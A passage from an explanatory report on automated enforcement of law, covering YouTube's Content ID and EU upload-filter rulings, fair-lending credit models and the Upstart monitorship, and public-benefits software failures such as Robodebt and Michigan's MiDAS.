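The first two rows don't show that 99.5% of claims are right, nor does the third show that two-thirds are wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that an uploader also wins if the rights holder does not respond within 30 days, so many of the uploaders' wins involve no judgment about copyright. The uploaders who dispute a claim are also presumably those with the best cases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that other creators accept claims they think are wrong because they are afraid of losing their channels.

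In *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading 790 private videos of old classical works. They used Creative Commons recordings, which YouTube's own policy excludes from Content ID. The system flagged 359 of the videos (45%). It usually recognised the composition but always matched it to the wrong recording, so a 1960s performance of Bach might be identified as someone else's from 2010. It was much more accurate on modern commercial music, where 97.9% of its flags identified the right work, but it missed 45% of those protected recordings. It flagged about 90% of the major labels' recordings and roughly half of the others.

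Content ID is therefore fairly good at identifying the music in a video, but much worse at determining whether anyone has a legal right to claim it. One reason is that YouTube relies on rights holders to update their entries when a work enters the public domain, which costs them income, and does not ask them when a copyright expires. The audit did not test fair use, where the gap is probably wider. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) notes that a filter can label content as unauthorised without determining whether the use is legal. For example, Lenz's video would match Prince's recording perfectly even if the use was fair.

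### The EU court on upload filters

A 2019 EU directive comes close to requiring systems like Content ID. Under Article 17, a large sharing platform is liable for infringing uploads unless it has made "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out works that rights holders have identified. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the rule, arguing that it forced platforms to use filters that would block lawful speech.

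The EU institutions denied that the directive limited free expression, and argued that the legislature was not responsible for any limit. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU rejected both arguments. It found that the duty in practice requires platforms to check uploads in advance, and that those with many uploads have to use automatic tools, since nobody at the hearing could name an alternative. The resulting limit on expression was "attributable to the EU legislature", even though private companies operate the filters.

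The CJEU nevertheless upheld the rule because the directive contains safeguards. Platforms need only make their best efforts to block infringing works, but they must actually avoid blocking lawful uploads, including quotations and parodies. The Court reaffirmed that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would have to assess copyright exceptions itself to know whether the upload was unlawful.

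The ruling limits what a filter may do but sets no threshold. Germany had already set one in its 2021 law implementing the directive. Platforms there must presume that certain small, non-commercial uses are lawful, and may not block them automatically. The limits include 15 seconds of film or music and 160 characters of text. The upload must also combine the extract with other material and use less than half of the original work. A 14-second clip in a video review would qualify. Lenz's 29 seconds would be too long, though she could mark the upload as lawful herself. The figures are arbitrary, but a parliament chose them in public and engineers can implement them in code.

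### What appeals have changed

Most reversals happen inside the platforms. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions internally in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Nearly all the original decisions enforced the platforms' own rules, so most of the reversals probably corrected interpretations of those rules rather than of the law.

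Users can then go to one of the independent dispute bodies that EU member states certify. Users pay little or nothing, the platform pays most of the cost, and the decision does not bind the platform. The largest set of figures is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes and decided over 10,200. In 72% of those decisions it found for the user by default, because the platform had not sent the content. In the nearly 3,000 cases where it saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The figure was 52% for posts the platform had removed and 63% for posts it had left up, so platforms made both kinds of error. Because users chose which disputes to bring, these percentages can't serve as an error rate for moderation in general.

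The centre judges only whether platforms followed their own rules. User Rights, a body in Berlin, also considers whether a post is legal. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified, and 72.1% in cases with a substantive legal review. Some of them work for User Rights and have an interest in the system's success, but they also report that Meta's platforms handled the content as User Rights recommended in only about 13% of cases, compared with about 90% for TikTok.

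Meta also funds the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on individual posts against the company's rules and human rights standards. Meta has committed to carrying out those rulings, but it can ignore the Board's advice on policy. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and 74% were complete, in progress or things that Meta said it already did. Including the last category overstates the Board's influence. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had answered 326 recommendations by December 2025. In a review of its first five years, the Board conceded that at times the "hoped-for impact did not materialize", according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

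None of these bodies can settle what a statute means. If User Rights decides that a post is lawful satire, another platform may still remove the same words as a criminal insult, and the dispute may never reach a court.

### Is this censorship by delegation?

Critics say such laws let a government censor through private companies. To punish a speaker, the state normally has to prove its case before a judge. If it fines platforms for the posts they miss, it can get the same post removed without a hearing, then blame the company for removing it. Whatever the constitutional limits on delegating to private companies, the *Poland* ruling supports the core of this complaint, because the EU institutions had tried to disclaim responsibility for the filters that their own directive made necessary.

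Defenders reply that courts could never handle the volume, which is a good reason to let platforms decide first but not to let them make the final decision. Suppose a judge works 1,600 hours a year and spends ten minutes on each case. Deciding all of YouTube's Content ID claims for 2025 would take about 260,000 judges, and deciding only the disputed ones would take about 1,300. The 10,698 claims that reached the last stage would need little more than one judge, or about 50 if each claim took a full day.

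More people would reach the last stage if disputing a claim felt safer. Much of the volume is also automated. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search handled over five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, largely because of automated reporting, and that Google had never indexed many of the pages they targeted. Charging for baseless requests would reduce the load without involving judges.

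The charge of censorship fits the Take It Down Act better than the DSA. Under the DSA, a platform may leave a doubtful post up while it investigates, and the user can appeal. HateAid's figures suggest that under-removal is at least as serious a problem there as over-removal. The Take It Down Act penalises platforms for each unlawful image they fail to remove, protects them when they remove lawful images in good faith, and gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting the removal. The 48-hour limit is reasonable because copies of intimate images spread within hours. Congress could keep it and still let the person who posted the image ask for a quick review afterwards.

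Regulators could also ask platforms how many lawful posts they remove for each unlawful one, which would be more informative than accuracy. The DSA already requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but a platform using the classifier in the worked example could truthfully report 98% accuracy while removing 2.2 lawful posts for each unlawful one.

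## Coding fair-lending law into credit models

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and widened in 1976, a US lender must tell rejected loan applicants why they were turned down and may not reject anyone because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. The Act gives no formula for meeting either duty, so whoever builds a credit model has to decide how to rank the reasons for a denial, how large a gap between groups calls for action, and how much accuracy to give up to narrow that gap.

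### Two lawful reasons for one refusal

Lenders normally have 30 days after an application is complete to send an adverse action notice, the letter that explains a refusal. Congress wanted applicants to learn specifically why they had fallen short of the lender's standards. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which gives examples such as "their short residence in the area" and a recent change of job.

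The detailed rules are in the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, which must be factors the model scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal factor, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

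The commentary describes two ways to pick those reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark. Either way, the factor with the largest shortfall comes first. Suppose a model gives points for time at the current address (factor A) and for unused credit on the applicant's cards (factor B).

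| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: time at address | 20 | 45 | **25** | 25 | 5 |
| B: unused credit | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | **12** |

The main reason for the denial is A, the recent move, when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but B, the high card balance, when compared with those who only just passed. This could happen if people who only just passed had often moved recently too but made up for it with low card balances. The applicant would then differ from them mainly in card balance.

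Both reasons are lawful, but they suggest different responses. An applicant who reads "length of residence" can only wait, while one who reads about card balances can start paying them down. A lender whose model had two factors would probably list both, but in a model with forty, a factor that ranks third under one baseline may rank tenth under the other and drop off the notice. Comparing the applicant with people near the pass mark seems closer to what Congress wanted, because it identifies what separated the applicant from those who got a loan. But the commentary does not prefer this method, and it also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those from either baseline.

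These methods suit a scorecard, where each factor earns points and the points add up. In many machine-learning models the factors interact, so a high card balance might count against only applicants who have recently moved. The developer then needs a way to divide the shortfall between the two factors. Common techniques for this also compare the applicant with a reference group, which someone still has to choose.

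### When a gap calls for action

From 1977 until July 2026, the regulations under the Act also recognised disparate impact, which arises when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Under the traditional three-step test, a court asks whether the model causes such an effect, then whether it serves a legitimate business need, and then whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need.

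For the first step, lenders often use the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 510 of 1,000 Black applicants, the ratio is 51% divided by 60%, or 0.85. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, only a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so this lender could stop there. Under a stricter threshold of 0.90, it would have to look for a fairer model. Approving 30 more Black applicants would bring the ratio up to 0.90.

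A low ratio does not establish a violation, because the lender may have a good reason for the gap and no better alternative. The ratio can also be wrong, because lenders often have to estimate applicants' race. One common method, which the Bureau has used, relies on surnames and addresses.

To look for a less discriminatory model, a developer trains many versions, leaving out different variables and changing the training settings, and records each version's error and ratio. Suppose one version raises the ratio from 0.85 to 0.91 but predicts repayment slightly less well. Upstart, an online lender, and an independent monitor worked together for more than three years without agreeing on when a lender has to adopt a version like that.

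### Upstart lets a monitor in

Upstart's platform assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model factors in where applicants studied as well as the usual credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students were charged more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. After talks with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, it agreed in December 2020 to let the law firm Relman Colfax test the model and publish reports, though no court or regulator had ordered it to.

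Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by average admission-test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as the rest.

The monitor first looked for proxies, or variables that help a model mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports no evidence of any. Some variables could predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no sign that this was the main reason they were useful. The monitor tested the variables one at a time, so it could have missed two that together act as a proxy.

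The approval rates showed a problem for Black applicants, whose ratio against white applicants was below 0.90 in every period tested. Women and, in the later data, Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates, but their ratios stayed above 0.90. Upstart called the gap for Black applicants "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement reported in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

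The monitor then searched for alternatives and found a version that would have narrowed the gap. By the time it finished, Upstart had replaced the model, so the monitor recommended a procedure for future updates rather than that version. Upstart accepted most of the procedure but rejected the monitor's test of whether an alternative is accurate enough.

### A dispute over a few points of error

Upstart tests a model by splitting past loans into batches, training the model on all but one and measuring its error on the batch left out. It repeats this until it has used every batch. The error varies from batch to batch, and the two sides disagreed about how to treat the variation. These figures are invented but on a similar scale to the monitor's:

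| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of existing model | 70 | 85 | 100 | 115 | 130 | 100 |
| Error of fairer model | 75 | 92 | 106 | 120 | 137 | 106 |
| Difference | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Upstart compares the models batch by batch. Here the fairer model is worse in every batch, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and Upstart would reject the fairer model. The monitor instead calculated how far the existing model's average might move by chance and accepted any alternative within that range. In this example the range is about 10.6 points either way, so the fairer model's average of 106 passes easily. For Upstart's actual model, the monitor put the range at 10 points, or about 5 if it used more batches.

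The monitor reasoned that Upstart had released its model knowing it might perform anywhere in that range, so it could hardly object to an alternative that would probably perform within the same range. Statistically, this is the weaker argument, because a consistent loss can matter even when it is smaller than the usual variation. A shop whose takings vary by £100 a day still loses £2,190 a year if a change costs it £6 a day. Some batches are hard for both models to predict, and comparing the models batch by batch removes that shared variation.

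But the monitor had better evidence on whether the difference would matter in practice. It trained two simplified models on loans from before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the fairer model did better in two of five batches. The second result is more relevant because a lender always uses its model on later applicants than those in the training data. It is not conclusive, though. The monitor could not use Upstart's full model, and it chose which variables to drop using data that included the later loans, which may have made the fairer model look better than it was.

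Upstart typically updates its model only if the average error falls by at least one point, because an update costs money. By that standard, a loss of six points matters, but a loss of 0.4 points is too small to.

The result also depends on what counts as an error. Upstart's measure combined the risk of default with the chance that a borrower repays early, which deprives investors of interest. The monitor found a potential alternative that was essentially indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default alone. A court might accept early repayment as a legitimate business concern but not as a reason to approve fewer Black applicants. Upstart in effect took a position on that question when it chose the measure.

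### Why the law did not supply a number

Relman Colfax found that neither agencies nor courts had set a concrete threshold. Under the Bureau's commentary at the time, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. Upstart could rely on "as well" and the monitor on "reasonably". Bank examiners' procedures referred to an alternative that was "approximately equally effective". The federal housing department had declined to put "equally effective" in its rule, which required only that another practice could serve the lender's interests. Some courts used the phrase but read it to mean comparable rather than identical.

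The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. But it objected that, in practice, a fairer model usually does slightly worse on whatever measure the existing model was built to optimise, so a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever switch. Some other lenders accept a fixed loss, such as 5% on a standard measure of accuracy. They often tolerate the same loss when a model ages, so they would struggle to argue that it is unacceptable only when it comes from a fairer model. This seems the best approach available, because it holds the lender to a figure it chose for reasons unrelated to race.

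The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records an impasse. Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It had also developed a new way to search for fairer models but, because of the cost, planned to use it for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80. According to a joint statement on Upstart's website, the monitor did not validate the company's claims for this approach. The company, the monitor and both advocacy groups asked regulators to explain how lenders should identify and choose among alternatives. Two years later, the Bureau decided that the Act did not require lenders to search for alternatives.

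### The Bureau changes its reading

The Bureau's first retreat concerned the notices. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, it had told lenders that they could not excuse a breach by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a second circular, which Compliance Alliance reposted, it had told lenders using AI to pick a reason from its sample checklist only if that reason specifically and accurately described why they had refused the applicant.

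The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The law firm WBK reports that the Bureau withdrew multiple items on AI and adverse action notices. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that the Bureau described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

The withdrawal of the circulars changed little for the developer who maintains the code that picks the reasons a lender gives. The circulars had mostly applied existing rules to newer models, and the commentary still requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A developer who removed the accuracy checks because of the withdrawal would have put the lender in breach.

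The change on disparate impact went much further. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* notes that the regulation had referred to an "effects test" in largely the same wording since 1977. The CFPB's April 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, deleted the test and added a sentence stating that the Act does not provide for it. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied to intentionally help or harm a protected group. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July.

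The Bureau bases its case on the statute's words. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has found disparate impact in laws that refer to the consequences of an action, for instance by forbidding conduct that would "otherwise adversely affect" someone. The Bureau sees no such words in the lending law, and argues that its predecessor relied on congressional reports instead of the text. It also worries that fear of liability could lead lenders to take race into account when they set policies.

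Opponents of the Bureau's reading point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. Their best argument is that in 2015 the Supreme Court held that a section of the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, even though that section bans discrimination in home loans without mentioning effects. The Bureau replies that the Court barely explained this holding and that a neighbouring section does mention effects. The reply is reasonable, but it shows that the lack of a reference to effects doesn't settle the question by itself. One federal appeals court has held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and since *Loper Bright* the courts will decide the question for themselves.

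They may do so soon. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the rule on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Theirs is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### Massachusetts and New Jersey

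States can act without the Bureau. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest failed to reduce the risk of its AI models harming non-white and non-citizen consumers (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). It also alleged that Earnest had a "Knock-Out Rule" that automatically denied applications based on immigration status (Orrick, *Massachusetts attorney general settles with student lender for $2.5M*, 2025).

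A reviewer can find a knock-out rule by reading the code, but has to compare outcomes to find a disparity in a trained model. A lender that never makes that comparison can truthfully say it doesn't know about the disparity.

Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest without a new law on AI, relying on the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and on federal fair-lending laws (Metrey, 2025, *No AI Law?*). The settlement took the place of a court order and requires Earnest to maintain a detailed governance structure, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Because the company settled, no judge had to decide how large a disparity is too large or how much accuracy a lender must give up.

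Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's argument that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. That argument could also apply to the search for fairer models. The finished model does not use an applicant's race, but the developer chooses it by checking how each racial group would fare. If the association is right, a lender could break federal law by running the search it uses to comply with New Jersey's. Comparing group outcomes probably does not treat any applicant differently, since everyone is assessed by the same model, but a court may have to decide.

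### When the reading changes but the model does not

Suppose a lender made searching for fairer models part of its development process in 2022 and chose its current model that way. After the federal rule changed on 21 July 2026, the model would still approve and refuse the same people. In the parental grant code, a developer could switch to a different reading of "month" by changing one word. No line of a trained model contains the lender's reading of disparate impact, because the lender applied that reading when it chose one version over the others. To apply a different reading, it has to choose or train another version.

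A lender may have little reason to change its credit model in response to the new federal rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Fair Housing Act still covers home loans, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules. One commenter on the federal rule expected banks to leave their compliance programmes largely unchanged because states and private parties could still bring claims. A lender could use one model where disparate impact is unlawful and another elsewhere, but it would have to maintain both and explain why an applicant's chances depend on the state.

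The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects a lender that drops the search in good-faith reliance on an official Bureau rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Taxpayers who relied on the IRS's online tools had no protection this strong. But the Act protects lenders only from claims under the Act itself, not from claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

The lender should keep the model versions it rejected, whichever reading of the law it applies, along with their errors and approval ratios and a note of the rule in force when it chose. If the law changes back, the lender can then see which alternatives it had and how much less accurate each would have been. Without those records, it would have to repeat the search on data that may no longer exist.

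### When the score is the decision

European law has focused on who makes the decision and how well they explain it. Under the EU's data protection regulation, people have a general right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Some exceptions to this right entitle the person to human review. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that the rule did not apply to it because it only produced scores and banks made the decisions.

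The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, holding that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. In this case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, an applicant would have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, since the bank did not know how the score worked and the agency had not refused the loan. The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by leaving the final step to a client.

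The Court did not say what share of refusals makes a bank's reliance on the score strong. A bank that follows the score 99% of the time is clearly covered, but one that overrides it in a fifth of cases has to judge for itself whether it is covered.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation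 against the company's interest in secrecy.

That kind of explanation can be more useful than a US notice. Suppose the pass mark in the earlier example is 65 points. The applicant has 50 and needs 15 more. A US notice based on people near the pass mark would list card balances first. But if the applicant paid them down enough to reach that group's average of 42 points for card balances, the total would rise only to 62, and the lender would refuse again. An explanation of how much the data would have to change would show that this isn't enough.

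The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their makers must examine the training data for possible bias, document the system and allow for human oversight. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, move the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The Act sets no equivalent of the 0.80 or 0.90 ratio, and if European lenders get such a threshold, it may well come from the standards committees.

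## Challenging and correcting a reading that software applies

People who lose food assistance can't apply to another government for it, the way a rejected borrower can try another lender. If a benefits program applies a wrong reading of the law, the people who depend on it have to get that reading corrected. Courts, auditors and inquiries have examined several such programs in detail, so public benefits offer the fullest record of how wrong readings are discovered and how long they take to correct.

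### Colorado launches at 67%

In September 2004 Colorado switched to a new computer system that decides who qualifies for food assistance, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other programmes. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that the system's programmers coded hundreds of rules incorrectly. Because of one error, the system refused Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no federal or state law contained. To adopt such limits, the state would normally have had to publish a proposal and take public comments. Citron argues that automated systems make rules and decide cases at the same time, without the legal safeguards required for either.

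County governments, whose staff had to use the system, warned that it wouldn't work. The state had agreed to wait until the system processed 95% of cases accurately, but launched it at 67%, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *20th Anniversary Milestones* (2018). The center and other advocates had asked a judge to stop the launch, but the judge refused because the system had not yet harmed anyone.

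They returned to court a few months later, when tens of thousands of people were going without food or medical care. The court's order in late 2004 required the state to clear its backlog, improve its notices and set up emergency processing for people who had lost benefits, according to the advocacy group NCLEJ. A settlement in 2006 set targets for speed and accuracy, and the state remained under oversight until 2017. The $9.4 million that Colorado repaid in 2008 for errors in food assistance, as Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports, went to the US Department of Agriculture and not to the families.

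Besides applying misread rules, the system crashed when too many people used it and had lost data in the move from the old computers. Applicants could not tell from a refusal letter which of these faults was to blame. The letters are still poor. The state auditor found at least one error in 90% of the system's Medicaid letters, some of which both approved and denied benefits (Colorado Center on Law and Policy, 2025).

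### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

Colorado's programmers departed from the law when they coded it, whereas in Australia officials chose an unlawful method and used software to apply it. From July 2015, the welfare department compared people's benefit records with their tax records to find overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights.

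Suppose someone earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, loses the job, and lawfully claims benefits for the other 16 fortnights of the year. Their earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 10 fortnights in work | 16 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,600 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

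Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. Someone who earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be due only A$200. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 16 fortnights and issues a demand for A$6,400, although the person owes nothing.

Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the royal commission's expert explained that it fails for casual workers, and for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Both groups are among the people most likely to claim benefits for part of a year. They could correct the figures with their payslips, but the scheme reached back to 2010–11, and many no longer had payslips from that far back.

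Members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals saw early that averaging was flawed. They struck it down in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and each bound the department only in that case. The department could cancel one person's debt without appealing, which kept the question from reaching a court that might have settled it for everyone.

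In November 2019 the Australian government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*) and collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). A 2020 class action settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with only A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of income averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law.

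### Michigan treats a mismatch as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud decisions in October 2013 with a system called MiDAS. Fraud requires an intentional falsehood, but MiDAS inferred fraud from discrepancies in the records or an unanswered questionnaire. Some discrepancies came from spreading a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt.

The penalty was four times the benefit. A law professor who represented claimants gives the example of someone who received $10,000 and would be billed $50,000 plus interest (Kohl, in *Automated Stategraft*). The agency sent many notices to old addresses, and anyone who missed the 30-day appeal deadline lost the chance to argue that no fraud had taken place.

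Kohl reports that MiDAS issued more than 60,000 fraud findings by August 2015, with an error rate of 93%, and wrongly accused 40,000 people. These figures are inconsistent, since 93% of 60,000 is almost 56,000. The rate seems to come from a narrower state review, which found at least 20,000 false accusations, according to Courthouse News. Even the lowest count is very large for a system that ran for 22 months.

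The errors came to light when claimants contested their bills and their lawyers found that the agency had no evidence for the charges. The state refunded money it had wrongly collected. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court also approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The settlement came more than eight years after the suit began and averages about $6,700 per person before legal fees. According to Kohl, the agency was still taking wages and tax refunds from some people who had missed the appeal deadline.

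The agency also had a financial reason not to look closely. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. That rise should have prompted someone to check a sample of cases by hand.

### Arkansas skips the public notice

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas visited disabled and older people and used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care each person needed. The state then replaced their judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Some of the several thousand people in the programme gained hours, but many lost them.

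Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented some of the people who lost hours, challenged how the state had adopted the algorithm. The state had to give the public notice of a new rule and a chance to comment, but it had not explained in its notice that an algorithm would set people's hours. In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm until it followed the proper procedure. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) lists this kind of claim and the constitutional right to due process among the legal grounds for contesting such systems.

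The litigation also revealed that a contractor's software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. Public comment on the method could not have caught the mistake because it was in the code. The judge's order awarded no compensation and left Arkansas free to adopt the same algorithm again after proper notice. The state switched to a different assessment in 2019.

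### Seven remedies compared

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Could it reach private software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and comment before coding | An unlawful or harsh rule that the agency states openly | Coding mistakes made afterwards | Only if a regulator makes firms publish their readings |
| Published source code | Differences between the law and the code | Bad data, and errors nobody looks for | Rarely, because firms claim trade secrets |
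| Reasons that cite the provision applied | Results with no legal basis | People who never receive or understand the letter | Yes, as with credit refusals |
| Test cases agreed with the regulator | Known hard cases, before launch | Cases nobody thought of | Yes, especially where a firm needs approval |
| Independent audit | Patterns, including errors in people's favour | Errors the auditor shares with the agency | Yes, by law or by agreement |
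| Appeal to a person who can override | Unusual facts and individual mistakes | Everyone who doesn't appeal | Yes, if the law requires it |
| Class action | Losses too small for one person to sue over | Harm that money can't repair years later | Sometimes, but many US contracts forbid it |

Publication and agreed test cases could each have exposed the flaw in Australia's income averaging. If the government had published a proposal to divide annual income by 26, welfare lawyers would have objected at once. Agreed test cases would have taken even less work, since one calculation for a worker with earnings in only 10 fortnights reveals the error. But the person choosing the cases would have to know how claimants live, because the program would have passed a test that included only people with steady jobs.

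The test cases also need correct answers from someone other than the team that wrote the program. If the agency's own specification supplies the answers, an unlawful method in it will pass every test. A regulator could draw up cases with claimants' lawyers, publish most of them and keep some back to catch code that passes only the published ones. Testing suits private software well because the company can keep its code secret. The IRS already makes tax software companies pass tests on sample returns before they can file electronically, though those tests would need to include disputed provisions, such as double-time pay, to catch a misreading.

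A duty to give reasons, by contrast, makes the agency look for legal authority. European administrative law generally requires an authority to state both the legal basis of a decision and how the facts bear on it, so that the person can contest it, as Guintchev and colleagues explain. Under that duty, a Robodebt letter would have had to cite a provision that allowed averaging, and no such provision existed. But software can print a plausible section number on every letter, so somebody still has to check that the section supports the result. Many letters fall well short of this standard. In Colorado, a 2023 audit found that more than 85% of people who lost benefits for not supplying information had never learned what information the state wanted, according to Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025).

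### Almost seven years for BOSCO's code

Outsiders found the omission in France's family benefit rules because they could read the code, but agencies often refuse to publish their code. In Spain, electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for the vulnerable-household discount. Errors in its configuration affected thousands of people. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the code. When the ministry did not provide it, Civio complained to the national transparency council in November 2018.

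The council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and the test results but not the code. Two lower courts agreed, holding that copyright protected the program and that attackers could study the code for weaknesses and reach connected tax and social security records. They also accepted the government's argument that BOSCO was just a tool, and that the legality of a refusal did not depend on the program because courts could still review each refusal.

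On 11 September 2025, Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, overturned those rulings in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* and held that Civio should have the source code. According to a summary of the judgment, the court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls the ruling a turning point.

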